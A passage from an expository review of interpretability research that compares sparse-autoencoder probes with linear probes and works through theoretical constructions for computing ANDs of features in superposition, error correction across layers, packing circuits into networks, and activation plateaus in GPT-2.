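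To imitate how a practitioner would choose a probe, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't improve the average when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. When some of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes had no advantage in a direct comparison.

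Kantamneni and colleagues also checked an earlier report by Bricken and colleagues that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes. When the SAE probes could combine information from all the words of a text, instead of only the last position, the share of datasets where they did better rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use all the words.

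Eight further tests changed the kind of text between training and testing, and here too the linear classifier often generalised better than the SAE probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. The best SAE feature had an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. The feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so the SAE had apparently learned the English phrase rather than a concept that holds across languages.

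Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that a linear probe outperforming an SAE does not prove that linear reading is sufficient, because the SAE may be poor at sparse inference. Their experiments with the true dictionary support this explanation. The "living room" feature could have a poor direction in the SAE's dictionary, or a good direction but an encoder that detects it only in English.

However, the reply does not yet give researchers a better tool. Learned dictionaries beat linear probes on held-out combinations only in the smaller synthetic problems, and language models plausibly have far more features. Kantamneni and colleagues warned that even a model's true features might help a probe only mildly, and they suggested tests on models whose features are known. The synthetic experiments are such a test, and the true dictionary helped a great deal in them.

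Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried per-input inference on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over three runs.

| Model and dictionary size | FISTA, learned dictionary | SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 features | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 features | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

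On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA with a learned dictionary beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 points in both models, which on Pythia-70M is about equal to the probe's variation between runs. None of these tests held out a combination of features, because no public benchmark does this for known concepts in natural text. They show that per-input inference is practical with 16,384 features, but not that it works better on new combinations in a language model.

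### An SAE that takes several passes

The search can also be built into the autoencoder. Vompa starts with the output of a Top-K SAE and refines it in several rounds. Each round computes the residual, updates all the feature values as in step 3 of ISTA, and keeps only the k largest instead of subtracting a penalty. Training sets the size of each update along with the encoder and the dictionary. Vompa calls the result IHT-SAE, after iterative hard thresholding.

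An existing alternative, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit. It picks the direction that best matches the residual, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats, without revising earlier values. Suppose two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.5, and their features have values 1 and 0.8. Matching pursuit gives the first feature a value of 1.4, because 0.4 of the second feature's contribution lies along the first direction, and this leaves only 0.6 for the second feature. IHT-SAE can correct such errors in later rounds.

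In simulations with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, Vompa found that this refinement recovered active features better than linear reading can. The results on real models were mixed. Vompa replaced a layer's activations with each autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss increased. For CLIP, a model trained on images and text, eight rounds of refinement reduced the increase from 0.056 to 0.023. For the language model Qwen3-4B, four rounds barely changed the increase, and sixteen raised it from 0.100 to 0.132. MP-SAE did better on both models, with increases of 0.020 for CLIP and 0.041 for Qwen3-4B.

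Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large feature values in Qwen3-4B. Matching pursuit removes these first, so they no longer obscure the smaller ones. This suggests the best search method depends on how a model's feature values are distributed. Like the text-classification tests, these experiments did not hold out any combination of features.

A network could also run the same kind of search internally. Vompa points to a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can run a learned version of ISTA across their layers. A language model could then use features packed too densely for linear probes or one-pass SAEs to read, though nobody knows how far real models do this.

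## Computing in one layer with fewer neurons than features

A network reads features mostly to combine them. Recognising the happy cat from the earlier example takes the AND of two on/off features, a nonlinear function that is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The number of possible pairwise ANDs grows quickly, from 4,950 for 100 features to about 5 billion for 100,000.

A layer can store many features in few dimensions and still use a separate neuron for every output it computes from them. Alternatively, the outputs can share neurons, so that the layer computes more outputs than it has neurons. Researchers call both arrangements computation in superposition, although only the second saves neurons.

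### One threshold unit for each pair

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) calculates how wide the stored vector must be when every pair of features has its own threshold unit, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The feature directions are random with lengths close to 1, and a random set of k features, chosen independently of the directions, is on.

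The unit for features i and j has weights aᵢ + aⱼ, so its weighted sum is the reading of feature i plus that of feature j. Without interference this sum would be 0, 1 or 2, and any threshold between 1 and 2 would compute the AND. The obvious choice is the midpoint, 3/2.

Interference gives each feature's reading a standard deviation of about √(k/d), so the sum of two readings has one of about √(2k/d). Most errors come from pairs with one active member. There are k(m − k) such pairs, and each sum is normally only 1/2 below the threshold. The chance that interference pushes a given sum over it is roughly e^(−d/(16k)). The expected number of errors is this chance times the number of pairs, and it vanishes once d exceeds

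16k ln(k(m − k))

One can also ask for something weaker, namely that all outputs are right on almost every input. Let L₁ = √(2 ln k) and L₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)). The highest reading among the k active features is about 1 + L₁√(k/d), and the highest among the absent ones is about L₀√(k/d). The unit that combines these two features is the most likely to fail. Its sum stays below 3/2 if d exceeds

4k(L₁ + L₀)²

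A better threshold reduces the width further. With 20 of 100,000 features on, about 2 million pairs have one active member, but only 190 have two. It therefore pays to raise the threshold, which gives the larger group more room. The threshold must still stay below the sum of the two lowest active readings, about 2 − 2L₁√(k/d). A suitable value exists if d exceeds

k(3L₁ + L₀)²

In the example, the best threshold at this width is about 1.6. The corresponding width for a vanishing expected number of errors is 2k(√2 L₁ + √(L₁² + L₀²))².

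Li and colleagues prove that all four widths are sharp as k and m/k grow, meaning that a slightly wider vector meets the requirement and a slightly narrower one fails it. The table gives these widths as multiples of k log m in two situations, and as numbers of dimensions for the example.

| Threshold | Requirement | Limit, log k negligible | When m = k⁴ | 20 of 100,000 features on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
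| 3/2 | Expected errors vanish | 16 | 20 | 4,640 |
| 3/2 | Almost surely no errors | 8 | 18 | 4,200 |
| Best | Expected errors vanish | 4 | 13.3 | 3,130 |
| Best | Almost surely no errors | 2 | 12.5 | 2,950 |

The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 apply only when log k is negligible compared with log m, which requires an enormous number of features. When m = k⁴, which is close to the example, the largest and smallest widths differ by a factor of 1.6 instead of 8. When log k is nearly as large as log m, all four widths are about 32k log k.

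The dimensions in the last column are rough because the formulas are for large k, and k is only 20 here. Li and colleagues also give a version that replaces L₁ and L₀ with normal quantiles. For the two no-error rows, it gives about 2,790 and 1,690 dimensions, which are the middle of the range over which success goes from rare to almost certain.

In simulations with 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, and a width at which the raised threshold should usually work, that threshold gave a perfect result on 3,984 of 4,096 random draws. The midpoint threshold did so on only 2. The simulations can handle a trillion features because they generate only the extreme readings that decide success. Like the earlier simulations of random dictionaries, they check the calculation, not whether trained networks resemble it.

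### Why errors come together

The two requirements differ because the units share readings. The example has about 5 billion pairs but only 100,000 feature readings, and each reading enters 99,999 sums. One unusual reading can therefore spoil many outputs at once.

If the vector has 4,200 dimensions and the threshold is 3/2, the readings have a standard deviation of 0.069. On about one input in 7,000, some active feature has a reading of 1.3 or more. About 190 absent features then have readings above 0.2, and each produces a false AND with that active feature. Such inputs are too rare to affect the chance of a perfect result, but each adds so many errors that they raise the average number of errors per input.

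The two measures can diverge widely, as an extreme simulation by Li and colleagues shows. It used 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, a total far larger than any network could have. All 4,096 draws were free of errors, yet the exact expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, almost all of it from draws too rare to appear in the sample. An average error count from a test set can be too low for the same reason, even if its standard error looks small.

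If no two pairs shared a feature, the two requirements would lead to the same width at a given threshold. The choice between them depends on the harm an error does. The chance of a perfect result matters if one wrong output spoils the result as much as a hundred would, but the expected number of wrong outputs is the better measure if each does separate harm.

### What the width depends on

The network could use less width by first recovering each feature separately. One threshold unit per feature turns the readings into values of 0 or 1, and a second layer computes the ANDs from those values without interference. The required width is then k(L₁ + L₀)², or about 1,050 dimensions in the example instead of 2,950. Less width is needed because a unit for one feature only has to separate the lowest active reading from the highest absent one, while a unit for a pair must also work when its sum contains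 the highest active reading or the two lowest. Recovery requires an extra layer with 100,000 units.

These widths also assume that the active set is independent of the feature directions. If someone can choose the set after seeing the directions, the width must grow in proportion to k² log m, as it did for linear probes that must work for every active set. Li and colleagues prove this for the midpoint threshold when log k is negligible compared with log m.

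The k log m scale comes from storing the features along random directions. Other ways of storing them need fewer dimensions, at least in theory. One is to number the features from 1 to m and store the coefficients of the polynomial p(y), the product of (y − l)² over all active features l. Then p(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it is not, so p(i) + p(j) is below 1/2 exactly when both features are active. For fixed i and j, this sum is a weighted sum of the coefficients plus a constant, so one threshold unit can compute the AND of the two features.

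The code needs only 2k numbers, or 40 in the example. But one coefficient can have about 200 digits, and the unit has to detect a difference of 1 in sums of such numbers. So the number of dimensions means little unless we also specify how the features are stored and how precisely the units read them.

If another layer uses the outputs, the network must store them too. Twenty active features form 190 active pairs. When the network writes each active output along its own random direction, the width that Li and colleagues can guarantee is sufficient grows in proportion to the number of active outputs. Storing the outputs can therefore take much more width than storing the inputs.

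### One neuron for two features

None of this reduces the number of units, which is still one per pair. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, however, shares its 40 neurons among 100 features. Each feature has a value between −1 and 1, and the training loss weights some features more than others.

The number of features each neuron served depended on how often the features were active. When every feature was active on 30 per cent of inputs or more, each neuron served a single feature. At 3 per cent, a few neurons served many of the least important features. When features were active on only one input in a thousand, every neuron served many features. Comparing losses across levels of sparsity can't establish how much this sharing helped, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

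Elhage and colleagues found a recurring arrangement in these networks, which they call asymmetric superposition. In their example, one neuron computes

ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

The neuron adds half its value to the output for |x₁| and twice its value to the output for |x₂|. For each feature, the product of the input and output weights has magnitude 1, so the neuron contributes the correct value to the |x₁| output when only x₁ is active and positive, and to the |x₂| output when only x₂ is active and negative. Other neurons handle the opposite signs.

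The two features interfere with each other unequally. If only feature 2 is active, with the value −1, the neuron outputs ½ and the output for feature 1 is wrong by ¼. If only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, the neuron outputs 2 and adds 4 to the output for feature 2, which should be zero. A second neuron corrects the larger error by suppressing the output for feature 2 whenever feature 1 is positive.

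Suppose the second neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and adds −5 times that value to the output for feature 2. The outputs also pass through a ReLU.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output for feature 1 | Correct value | Output for feature 2 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the suppression turns an excess of 4 into −1. The final ReLU sets any negative value to zero, so the suppression does not need to be exact. In the last row, the suppression also removes a correct answer. The arrangement therefore helps only if the two features are rarely active together. The second neuron must also serve another purpose, since otherwise giving each feature its own neuron would work better.

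The uneven weights can mislead a researcher who infers what a neuron represents from its strongest activations. This neuron reaches 2 for feature 1 alone but only ½ for feature 2 alone, so the strongest examples would nearly all involve feature 1. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in many of their networks' neurons and noted that it resembles one in language models, where a neuron's weaker activations often have other meanings.

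### Every pair from shared neurons

The task is again to compute the AND of every pair of on/off features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer in which every neuron helps compute the AND of many pairs. For now, each feature arrives as a separate number, without interference.

Without sharing, each pair takes one neuron, because ReLU(zᵢ + zⱼ − 1) is exactly the AND of zᵢ and zⱼ. For 100 features that means 4,950 neurons. The shared version works as follows:

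1. Connect each neuron to each feature with probability p. A connection has weight 1, and features without one have weight 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs the number of active features it is connected to, minus 1, or zero if there are none.
3. To read the AND of features i and j, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

The bias removes the effect of any single active feature, so a neuron responds only when at least two of the features connected to it are on. A single neuron's response doesn't identify which two. But all the neurons in the average are connected to both i and j, while their other connections differ at random, so they all respond when i and j are both on and only a few respond when another pair is on.

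The average in step 3 is a linear probe on the layer's activations. A neuron in the next layer can include the probe in its own weights, so the network needs no separate neuron for each pair.

In a layer with 1,000 neurons and 100 features, where each neuron is connected to each feature with probability 0.1, each neuron is connected to about 10 features. A neuron is connected to both features in a given pair with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so each pair has about 10 neurons in its circuit. The 100 features form 4,950 pairs, each with its own circuit, so each neuron belongs to about 50 circuits.

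Suppose exactly two features are on. If they are i and j, all 10 neurons in the circuit for this pair output 1, and the reading is 1. If they are i and some feature l outside the pair, a neuron in the circuit outputs 1 only if it is also connected to l. The chance of that is 0.1, so the false reading is about 0.1. If both features are outside the pair, a neuron must be connected to both, which has a chance of 0.01, so the false reading is about 0.01.

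These figures are averages, and individual pairs vary. A circuit of 10 neurons gives readings only in steps of 0.1, and when one member of the pair and one outsider are on, the reading is 0.5 or more in about one case in 600. Some circuits have fewer than 10 neurons. About 50 of the 4,950 pairs can be expected to share three neurons or fewer, and there is roughly a one in five chance that some pair shares none, in which case the layer can't compute that pair's AND. A designer could redraw the connections until every pair shared enough neurons.

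The result is still reasonably close to the best any layer of this size could do. On inputs with two active features, exactly one AND is on, so the earlier lower bound on interference applies to 4,950 outputs in 1,000 dimensions and gives a typical interference of at least 0.028. The random connections give about 0.044.

### Sparse and dense inputs

The false readings add up as more features become active. If one member of the pair is on, each additional active feature raises the reading by 0.1 on average. The table shows the average readings in the example as the total number of active features grows.

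| Active features (k) | Both members on | One member on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

With up to three active features, the readings are close to the right values. With ten, the reading for a pair with only one active member averages 0.9, nearly as high as when both members are active and no other features are. With 50, half of each neuron's features are active, so almost every neuron is active whichever pair is present.

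Yes/no readings stay accurate with somewhat more active features. All interference here is positive, so the reading is at least 1 whenever both members of a pair are on. A threshold just below 1 therefore never misses a true pair, and the only errors are false alarms. For a pair that shares exactly 10 neurons and has one active member, the chance of a false alarm is below 1 in 100,000 with three active features, about 0.5 per cent with five and about 40 per cent with ten.

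Someone who knew how many features were active could subtract the average interference. In the table, the gap between a true pair and a pair with one active member is 0.9 at every level of activity. But the readings also vary from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 when 50 features are active, so the two groups overlap heavily even after the correction.

The features must also be fully on or off. Two features at half strength add up to 1, which the bias cancels, so the neurons output zero. Hänni and colleagues call this restriction a limitation and think features with several levels or continuous values may well be common in real networks.

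### How the number of neurons grows

The designer has to lower the connection probability p to make the false readings smaller. But each pair still needs enough shared neurons, and in a layer of d neurons a pair shares p²d. With 100,000 neurons, p can fall to 0.01 and a pair still shares 10. One member and one outsider then give a false reading of about 0.01 instead of 0.1. A hundred times as many neurons reduce this error tenfold, so the required number of neurons grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

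The total number of features matters much less, because only active features interfere. The same 1,000 neurons could serve 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs, without changing the average readings in the table. However, the number of pairs that by chance share no neuron would rise from 0.2 to about 22. To prevent this, the number of shared neurons has to rise, but only slowly, as features are added.

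Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons. They prove that, for a fixed number of active features, a width of order log⁸m/ε² is then enough for every pair. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, about m²/2.

This guarantee helps only when m is large. Even ignoring the factor 1/ε² and other constants, log⁸m is smaller than the number of pairs only above roughly 10,000 features. For 100 features, log⁸m is about 200,000, or 40 times the number of pairs. The worked example uses far fewer connections than the proof requires, so some of its circuits are too small.

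The same method also computes ANDs of three features if every neuron has a bias of −2. The features in a triple share p³d neurons, so in a layer of 1,000 neurons, p must be about 0.22 for each triple to have 10. The layer then contains circuits for all 161,700 triples of 100 features. But when two features in a triple and one feature outside it are on, the false reading is about 0.22, twice the comparable error for pairs.

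A layer that computes ANDs of different numbers of features can represent any on/off function of a few features. For example, "exactly one of features i and j is on" equals zᵢ + zⱼ minus twice their AND. This doubles the error in the AND, and more complicated functions combine the errors of more terms.

### When the inputs are in superposition too

So far, the layer has received each feature as a separate number. In a real network, it would usually receive an activation vector h whose features already interfere. Hänni and colleagues handle this by building the probes into the neurons' weights. A neuron connected to 10 features has the sum of their 10 probes as its weight vector. The inner product of this weight vector with h equals the number of these features that are on, plus the interference from all 10 readings.

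In this arrangement, inactive features matter as well. A neuron picks up interference from every reading it includes, even if the feature in question is off. With random directions that serve as their own probes, a neuron connected to pm features has a weight vector about √(pm) long. The interference in its sum therefore has a standard deviation of about

√(pmk/d)

Suppose a 1,000-dimensional vector stores 2,000 features, two of which are active. The layer again has 1,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.1, so each neuron sums about 200 readings. The formula then gives interference of 0.63, which is large compared with the difference of 1 between one and two active features.

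The ReLU removes most of this interference from neurons with no active feature, because their sum without interference is −1. For a neuron with one active feature, that sum is 0, so any positive interference passes through, and the neuron outputs about 0.25 on average when it should output 0. Averaging over the 10 neurons in a circuit does not help, because the ReLU has already cut off the negative values that would have balanced the positive ones.

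More neurons and dimensions reduce the problem. If the number of neurons each pair shares stays fixed, p is proportional to 1/√d, so the standard deviation is proportional to √(mk)/d^(3/4). For a fixed number of active features, the number of features m that the layer can handle then grows like d^(3/2), so the width must grow like m^(2/3).

Hänni and colleagues give two different widths, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a single layer that computes all pairwise ANDs, even with superposed inputs. The width is m^(2/3) in the abstract but √m/ε² in the theorem in the body of the paper. The exponent 2/3 appears in the body in a theorem about deep networks of width m^(2/3)k². These networks carry out a long computation with m features at each step, alternating layers that compute with layers that reduce the accumulated interference.

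For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000. The estimate above supports m^(2/3) for the connections described here. The main text's only support for √m is a remark that careful tracking of the errors leads to it. The appendix derives √m from a theorem about a chosen list of roughly m pairs, but a list that long can cover every pair among only about √m features.

A width of √m may still be possible with other weights. Hänni and colleagues also state that a layer with random weights can make all the ANDs readable when m is any fixed power of d, because its neurons do not add up separate readings of inactive features.

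## Keeping interference from growing across layers

The single-layer AND construction leaves small errors in all its outputs. Unlike an error in a researcher's probe, which affects only her reading, an error in a neuron's output gives a wrong input to every neuron that uses it in the next layer. A deep network therefore has to stop these errors from building up.

The researcher can also clean interference from her readings by applying a threshold to each probe's output. To do the same, a network would need the extra layer described earlier, with one unit per feature, which would defeat the purpose of sharing neurons.

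### Features that a threshold separates but a circuit cannot use

Suppose interference from other features produces the following readings of "cat" and "happy".

| Text | Reading of "cat" | Reading of "happy" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy cat | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Sad cat | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Happy dog | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Sad dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 reads both features correctly in all four texts. But a threshold unit that adds the two readings can't compute their AND, because the sum is lower for the happy cat than for the sad cat or the happy dog. Weighting the two readings differently doesn't help, because the happy cat's pair of readings is a weighted average of the other three pairs, with weights of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. No linear probe can therefore give the happy cat a higher value than all the others.

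The network could first stretch each reading r with two ReLU neurons:

10 ReLU(r − 0.45) − 10 ReLU(r − 0.55)

This is 0 for readings up to 0.45 and 1 for readings from 0.55, so the AND becomes easy to compute. But any further error that moves a reading into the gap grows tenfold, and a gap of 0.001 would need weights of 1,000. Hänni and colleagues call a feature weakly linearly represented if some threshold on a linear probe separates on from off, however small the gap. They show that for some such features, no layer of ReLU neurons produces activations from which a threshold can detect the AND.

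They therefore work with a stronger requirement. A feature is ε-linearly represented if some probe bᵢ, which may include a constant, satisfies

|bᵢ·h − zᵢ| < ε on every input

This is a value reading with a fixed error. If ε is at most 1/4, the sum of two readings is above 3/2 when both features are on and below 3/2 otherwise, so a threshold computes the AND. Elhage and colleagues used a looser standard, in which a ReLU follows each probe and only the average error has to be small. A network that met this standard inside a layer would again need one neuron per feature.

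### How errors grow, and how thresholds remove them

Errors can grow even if every AND has its own neuron. If two readings are each within ε of the right value, the neuron ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) is within 2ε of their AND. A chain of ANDs can therefore double the error at every step. An error of 0.01 can grow to 0.32 after five steps, and another AND could double it to 0.64, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0 from 1.

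A network can keep interference from growing by resetting noisy values to 0 or 1 after each step. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) does this with two ReLU layers. The first computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4), and the second computes 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Any x up to 1/4 becomes exactly 0, and any x from 3/4 up becomes 1. Adler and Shavit describe the cut-off as 1/2, but their formula turns values between 1/4 and 3/4 into 2x − 1/2, so the reset is exact only if the noise is at most 1/4.

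To avoid using a separate neuron for every feature, the network has to apply such thresholds to neurons that each serve many features. Hänni and colleagues place an error-correction layer of this kind between computing layers. It receives m on/off features stored in d dimensions and returns them with interference reduced by a factor that grows like a power of log m. The layer works if m is at most about d^1.5 and the incoming interference is already at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

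A rough estimate gives the same limit on m:

1. Let each feature feed √d of the d neurons, chosen at random. Each neuron then adds up about m/√d readings.
2. If each reading has an independent error of about 1/√d, the sum has an error of about √m/d^(3/4).
3. A threshold can tell whether one of the neuron's features is on only if this error is well below 1, so m must stay below d^1.5.
4. The new reading of a feature is the average of its √d neurons after the threshold. Another active feature shares about one of them, so it adds about 1/√d.

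With fewer neurons per feature, each neuron would sum fewer readings and be less noisy, but one shared neuron would change the average by more than 1/√d.

The constants matter at practical widths. Suppose the layer has to halve incoming errors of 2/√d, with a threshold of 1/2 and a typical error of 1/8 in each neuron's sum. The estimated limit is then d^1.5/256 features. For 10,000 neurons, that is about 3,900 features, fewer than the 10,000 the layer could handle with one neuron per feature. The scheme saves neurons only when the layer has more than 65,536 of them.

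The deep networks of Hänni and colleagues have width about m^(2/3)k² and use one layer of each kind for every step of the circuit they emulate. Each step can have up to m AND, OR and similar gates, with at most two inputs per gate. For a fixed k, a network of width d can therefore emulate circuits of width about d^1.5. The number of steps can be as large as any fixed power of m.

The guarantee requires that at most k features are on at the start and after every step, and it can fail on a negligible fraction of such inputs. The factor k² is also a limitation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, m^(2/3)k² is smaller than m only when m exceeds k⁶, which is 64 features for k = 2 and 64 million for k = 20.

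### What the number of weights allows

The exponent 1.5 is specific to one arrangement of neurons. Adler and Shavit count weights to find a limit that applies to every arrangement.

Suppose an architecture must be able to compute any list of m pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. The same ANDs in a different order count as a different task, so there are at least m! tasks. Each task needs different weights, so for nearly all tasks the weights must hold about log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m. A fixed number of d × d matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight holds only a constant multiple of d² bits. The width d must therefore grow at least as fast as √(m log m), which means d neurons can compute at most order d²/log d outputs.

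For m = 1,000,000 ANDs, log₂(m!) is about 18.5 million bits. A layer with a single square weight matrix at 8 bits per weight needs at least 1,520 neurons to hold that many. Storing a million features takes far fewer neurons, because the width only has to grow like log m when the number of active features is fixed.

The bound still applies to networks that get a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half. If mistakes are allowed, two tasks that differ on a single input could use the same weights, so Adler and Shavit count only tasks that differ on a large enough share of inputs. The network's answers then identify its task despite the mistakes, just as an error-correcting code lets a reader recover a message with a few wrong letters.

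The argument does not give a minimum width for any particular task, since a task with a regular pattern may need far fewer bits. It also relies on the order of the outputs, and if the order doesn't matter, the proven minimum when errors are allowed falls from order m log m bits to order m. The single-layer construction for all pairs can use fewer neurons than this bound suggests because it reads each output with a separate probe, whose weights are outside the d × d matrices.

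### A construction close to that limit

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that needs only order √m log m neurons for m ANDs. At most two input features may be on. In the simplest case, each feature appears in only one AND:

1. Give each feature a random code, a list of d zeros and ones with roughly log m ones. The activation vector is the sum of the codes of the active features.
2. Read each feature by averaging the activations where its code has a one. The reading is about 1 for an active feature and at most about 1/log m for an absent one.
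3. Give each AND a random set of roughly log m neurons, called its output channel. Send the readings of both its inputs to all of them, with a bias of −1. The neurons output about 1 if both features are on and about 0 otherwise.
4. Average the channel's neurons, write the result in a new random code, and apply a threshold to every neuron.

The designer multiplies the matrices for reading and routing in advance, so the network uses the resulting d × d matrix and never stores the individual readings.

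The noise stays small because most false readings are exactly zero. Each neuron belongs to about √m channels, so it sums readings of about that many features. Around log m of these readings are false and nonzero, and each is at most about 1/log m, so together they add a constant amount of noise. Widening the layer by a constant factor brings the noise below the threshold. The threshold then outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the next layer starts without error and the network can have any number of layers. A random draw of codes may fail, but the designer can test every pair of inputs and draw again if one fails.

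This capacity is close to d², compared with d^1.5 for Hänni and colleagues, because Adler and Shavit tolerate larger reading errors. In the estimate above, each feature needs √d neurons to keep reading errors near 1/√d. Adler and Shavit accept errors of 1/log m, so they use only about log m neurons per channel. Each neuron then handles about √m features, compared with about m^(2/3) in Hänni and colleagues' scheme at a width of m^(2/3).

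A feature that appears in many ANDs complicates the construction, because its reading has to go to many channels. If two features each appear in m^(1/4) ANDs, they share about log m neurons by chance, as many as a channel contains. For a million ANDs, m^(1/4) is about 32. When features appear in more ANDs than that, Adler and Shavit give each feature one random set of neurons for all its ANDs, as in the single-layer construction. The noise stays low enough because only a limited number of features can appear in so many ANDs. An AND of a widely used feature and a rarely used one needs a third method.

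The construction also scales poorly with the number of active features. Allowing k active features adds a factor of order k2ᵏ log m, and k2ᵏ is about 21 million for k = 20. The k² factor in Hänni and colleagues' result grows much more slowly.

### Packing small networks into a large one

A single AND is a very simple circuit. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) pack many circuits, each a small multilayer network, into one large network. They conclude that the total number of weights in the small networks, rather than the total number of neurons, determines how many fit.

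A reader calculated that the noise in the post's construction would grow too much from layer to layer. A note added in August 2025 acknowledges that some of the mathematics was wrong but says the main conclusions hardly change. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a corrected version.

Suppose a large network with d neurons per layer has to run T circuits, each with w neurons per layer, and at most k circuits are active on one input. Since Tw is larger than d, the circuits must share neurons. The corrected construction copies each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the large network and reads it by averaging the copies. Two neurons of the same circuit never share a neuron of the large network, and two neurons of different circuits share at most one. The assignment changes at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with one another.

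The noise then develops as follows:

1. **Input.** The designer can choose how to write the circuits' inputs into the large network, so there is no error yet.
2. **Layer 1.** Active circuits leak into circuits that share their neurons. A neuron of one circuit shares a large neuron with its counterpart in another with probability S²w/d, and the leak is then 1/S of the signal. The mean squared leak from one active circuit is therefore w/d. With k active circuits, the typical error in an inactive circuit is √(kw/d).
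3. **Layer 2.** The weights of inactive circuits are still in the network. They turn the leaked signals into noise that enters the active circuits. All T circuits can contribute, which multiplies the error by √(Tw/d) and gives √(kT)w/d.
4. **Later layers.** Each layer adds a similar amount of noise to the active circuits. Their error at layer l is about √((l − 1)kT)w/d, while the error in inactive circuits stays at √(kw/d).

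The error grows slowly because a negative bias keeps the neurons of inactive circuits at zero when their inputs are slightly wrong, so noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit also uses. Without this, the error would grow by a factor of √(Tw/d) at every layer.

The next table shows the estimates for 10,000 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 10,000, with three circuits active. The circuits have 40,000 neurons per layer in total, four times as many as the network. The signal is about 1, and the formulas leave out constant factors.

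| Layer | Inactive circuits | Active circuits | Active circuits without noise suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.21 | 18 |

These are typical errors. In the worst case, a circuit shares neurons with all the active ones, and the leak can reach k/S. More copies reduce this leak, but with too many copies, some circuits have to share more than one neuron. In the example, S can be at most 25, so the worst leak is about 0.12 if that limit is achievable.

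The errors stay small on every input only if there are at most about d²/(k²w²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each circuit has w² weights per layer, so together they can have at most about d²/k² weights per layer. Capacity grows with the number of weights in the large network, as in Adler and Shavit's bound. The calculation assumes that the circuits run side by side, and it may not hold if some use the outputs of others.

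*Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected theory in a network whose hand-set weights rotate many two-dimensional inputs. The experimenter reported in a comment that the theory works when T(w/d)² is below 0.004. The example in the table is at 0.0016. But circuits share neurons only if Tw exceeds d, so meeting both conditions with circuits of width 4 would require a network more than 1,000 neurons wide. The experimenter noted that networks small enough for a laptop allow little superposition.

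The noise calculation also suggests that each circuit in a trained network should use only a small fraction of the neurons, because any connection that carries a signal also carries noise. A co-author of *Circuits in Superposition 2* found early signs of this in small networks with one computing layer. Their circuits connected to few neurons only when she added noise to the inputs to imitate noise from an earlier layer. She called the evidence very preliminary and thought the training loss was probably the wrong one for encouraging superposition.

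In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, about 20 per cent of feed-forward neurons are active at a time, many more than in this construction. But the theory does not require most neurons to be inactive, because a network can also suppress noise with active ones. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, where both neurons are off, and above 1, where both are on.

### Plateaus in GPT-2

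If a language model corrects small errors in its features, small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, tested this on GPT-2 small. They gave it texts of ten tokens (words or parts of words) and changed the last token's activation vector at the output of the first of the model's twelve blocks. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities.

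Rotating a real activation vector in a random direction hardly changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This flat region is called an activation plateau. Rotating artificial vectors, drawn at random with the same average and covariance as real ones, began to change the output immediately. These results fit the idea that a random change adds a little noise to many features and the model removes most of it.

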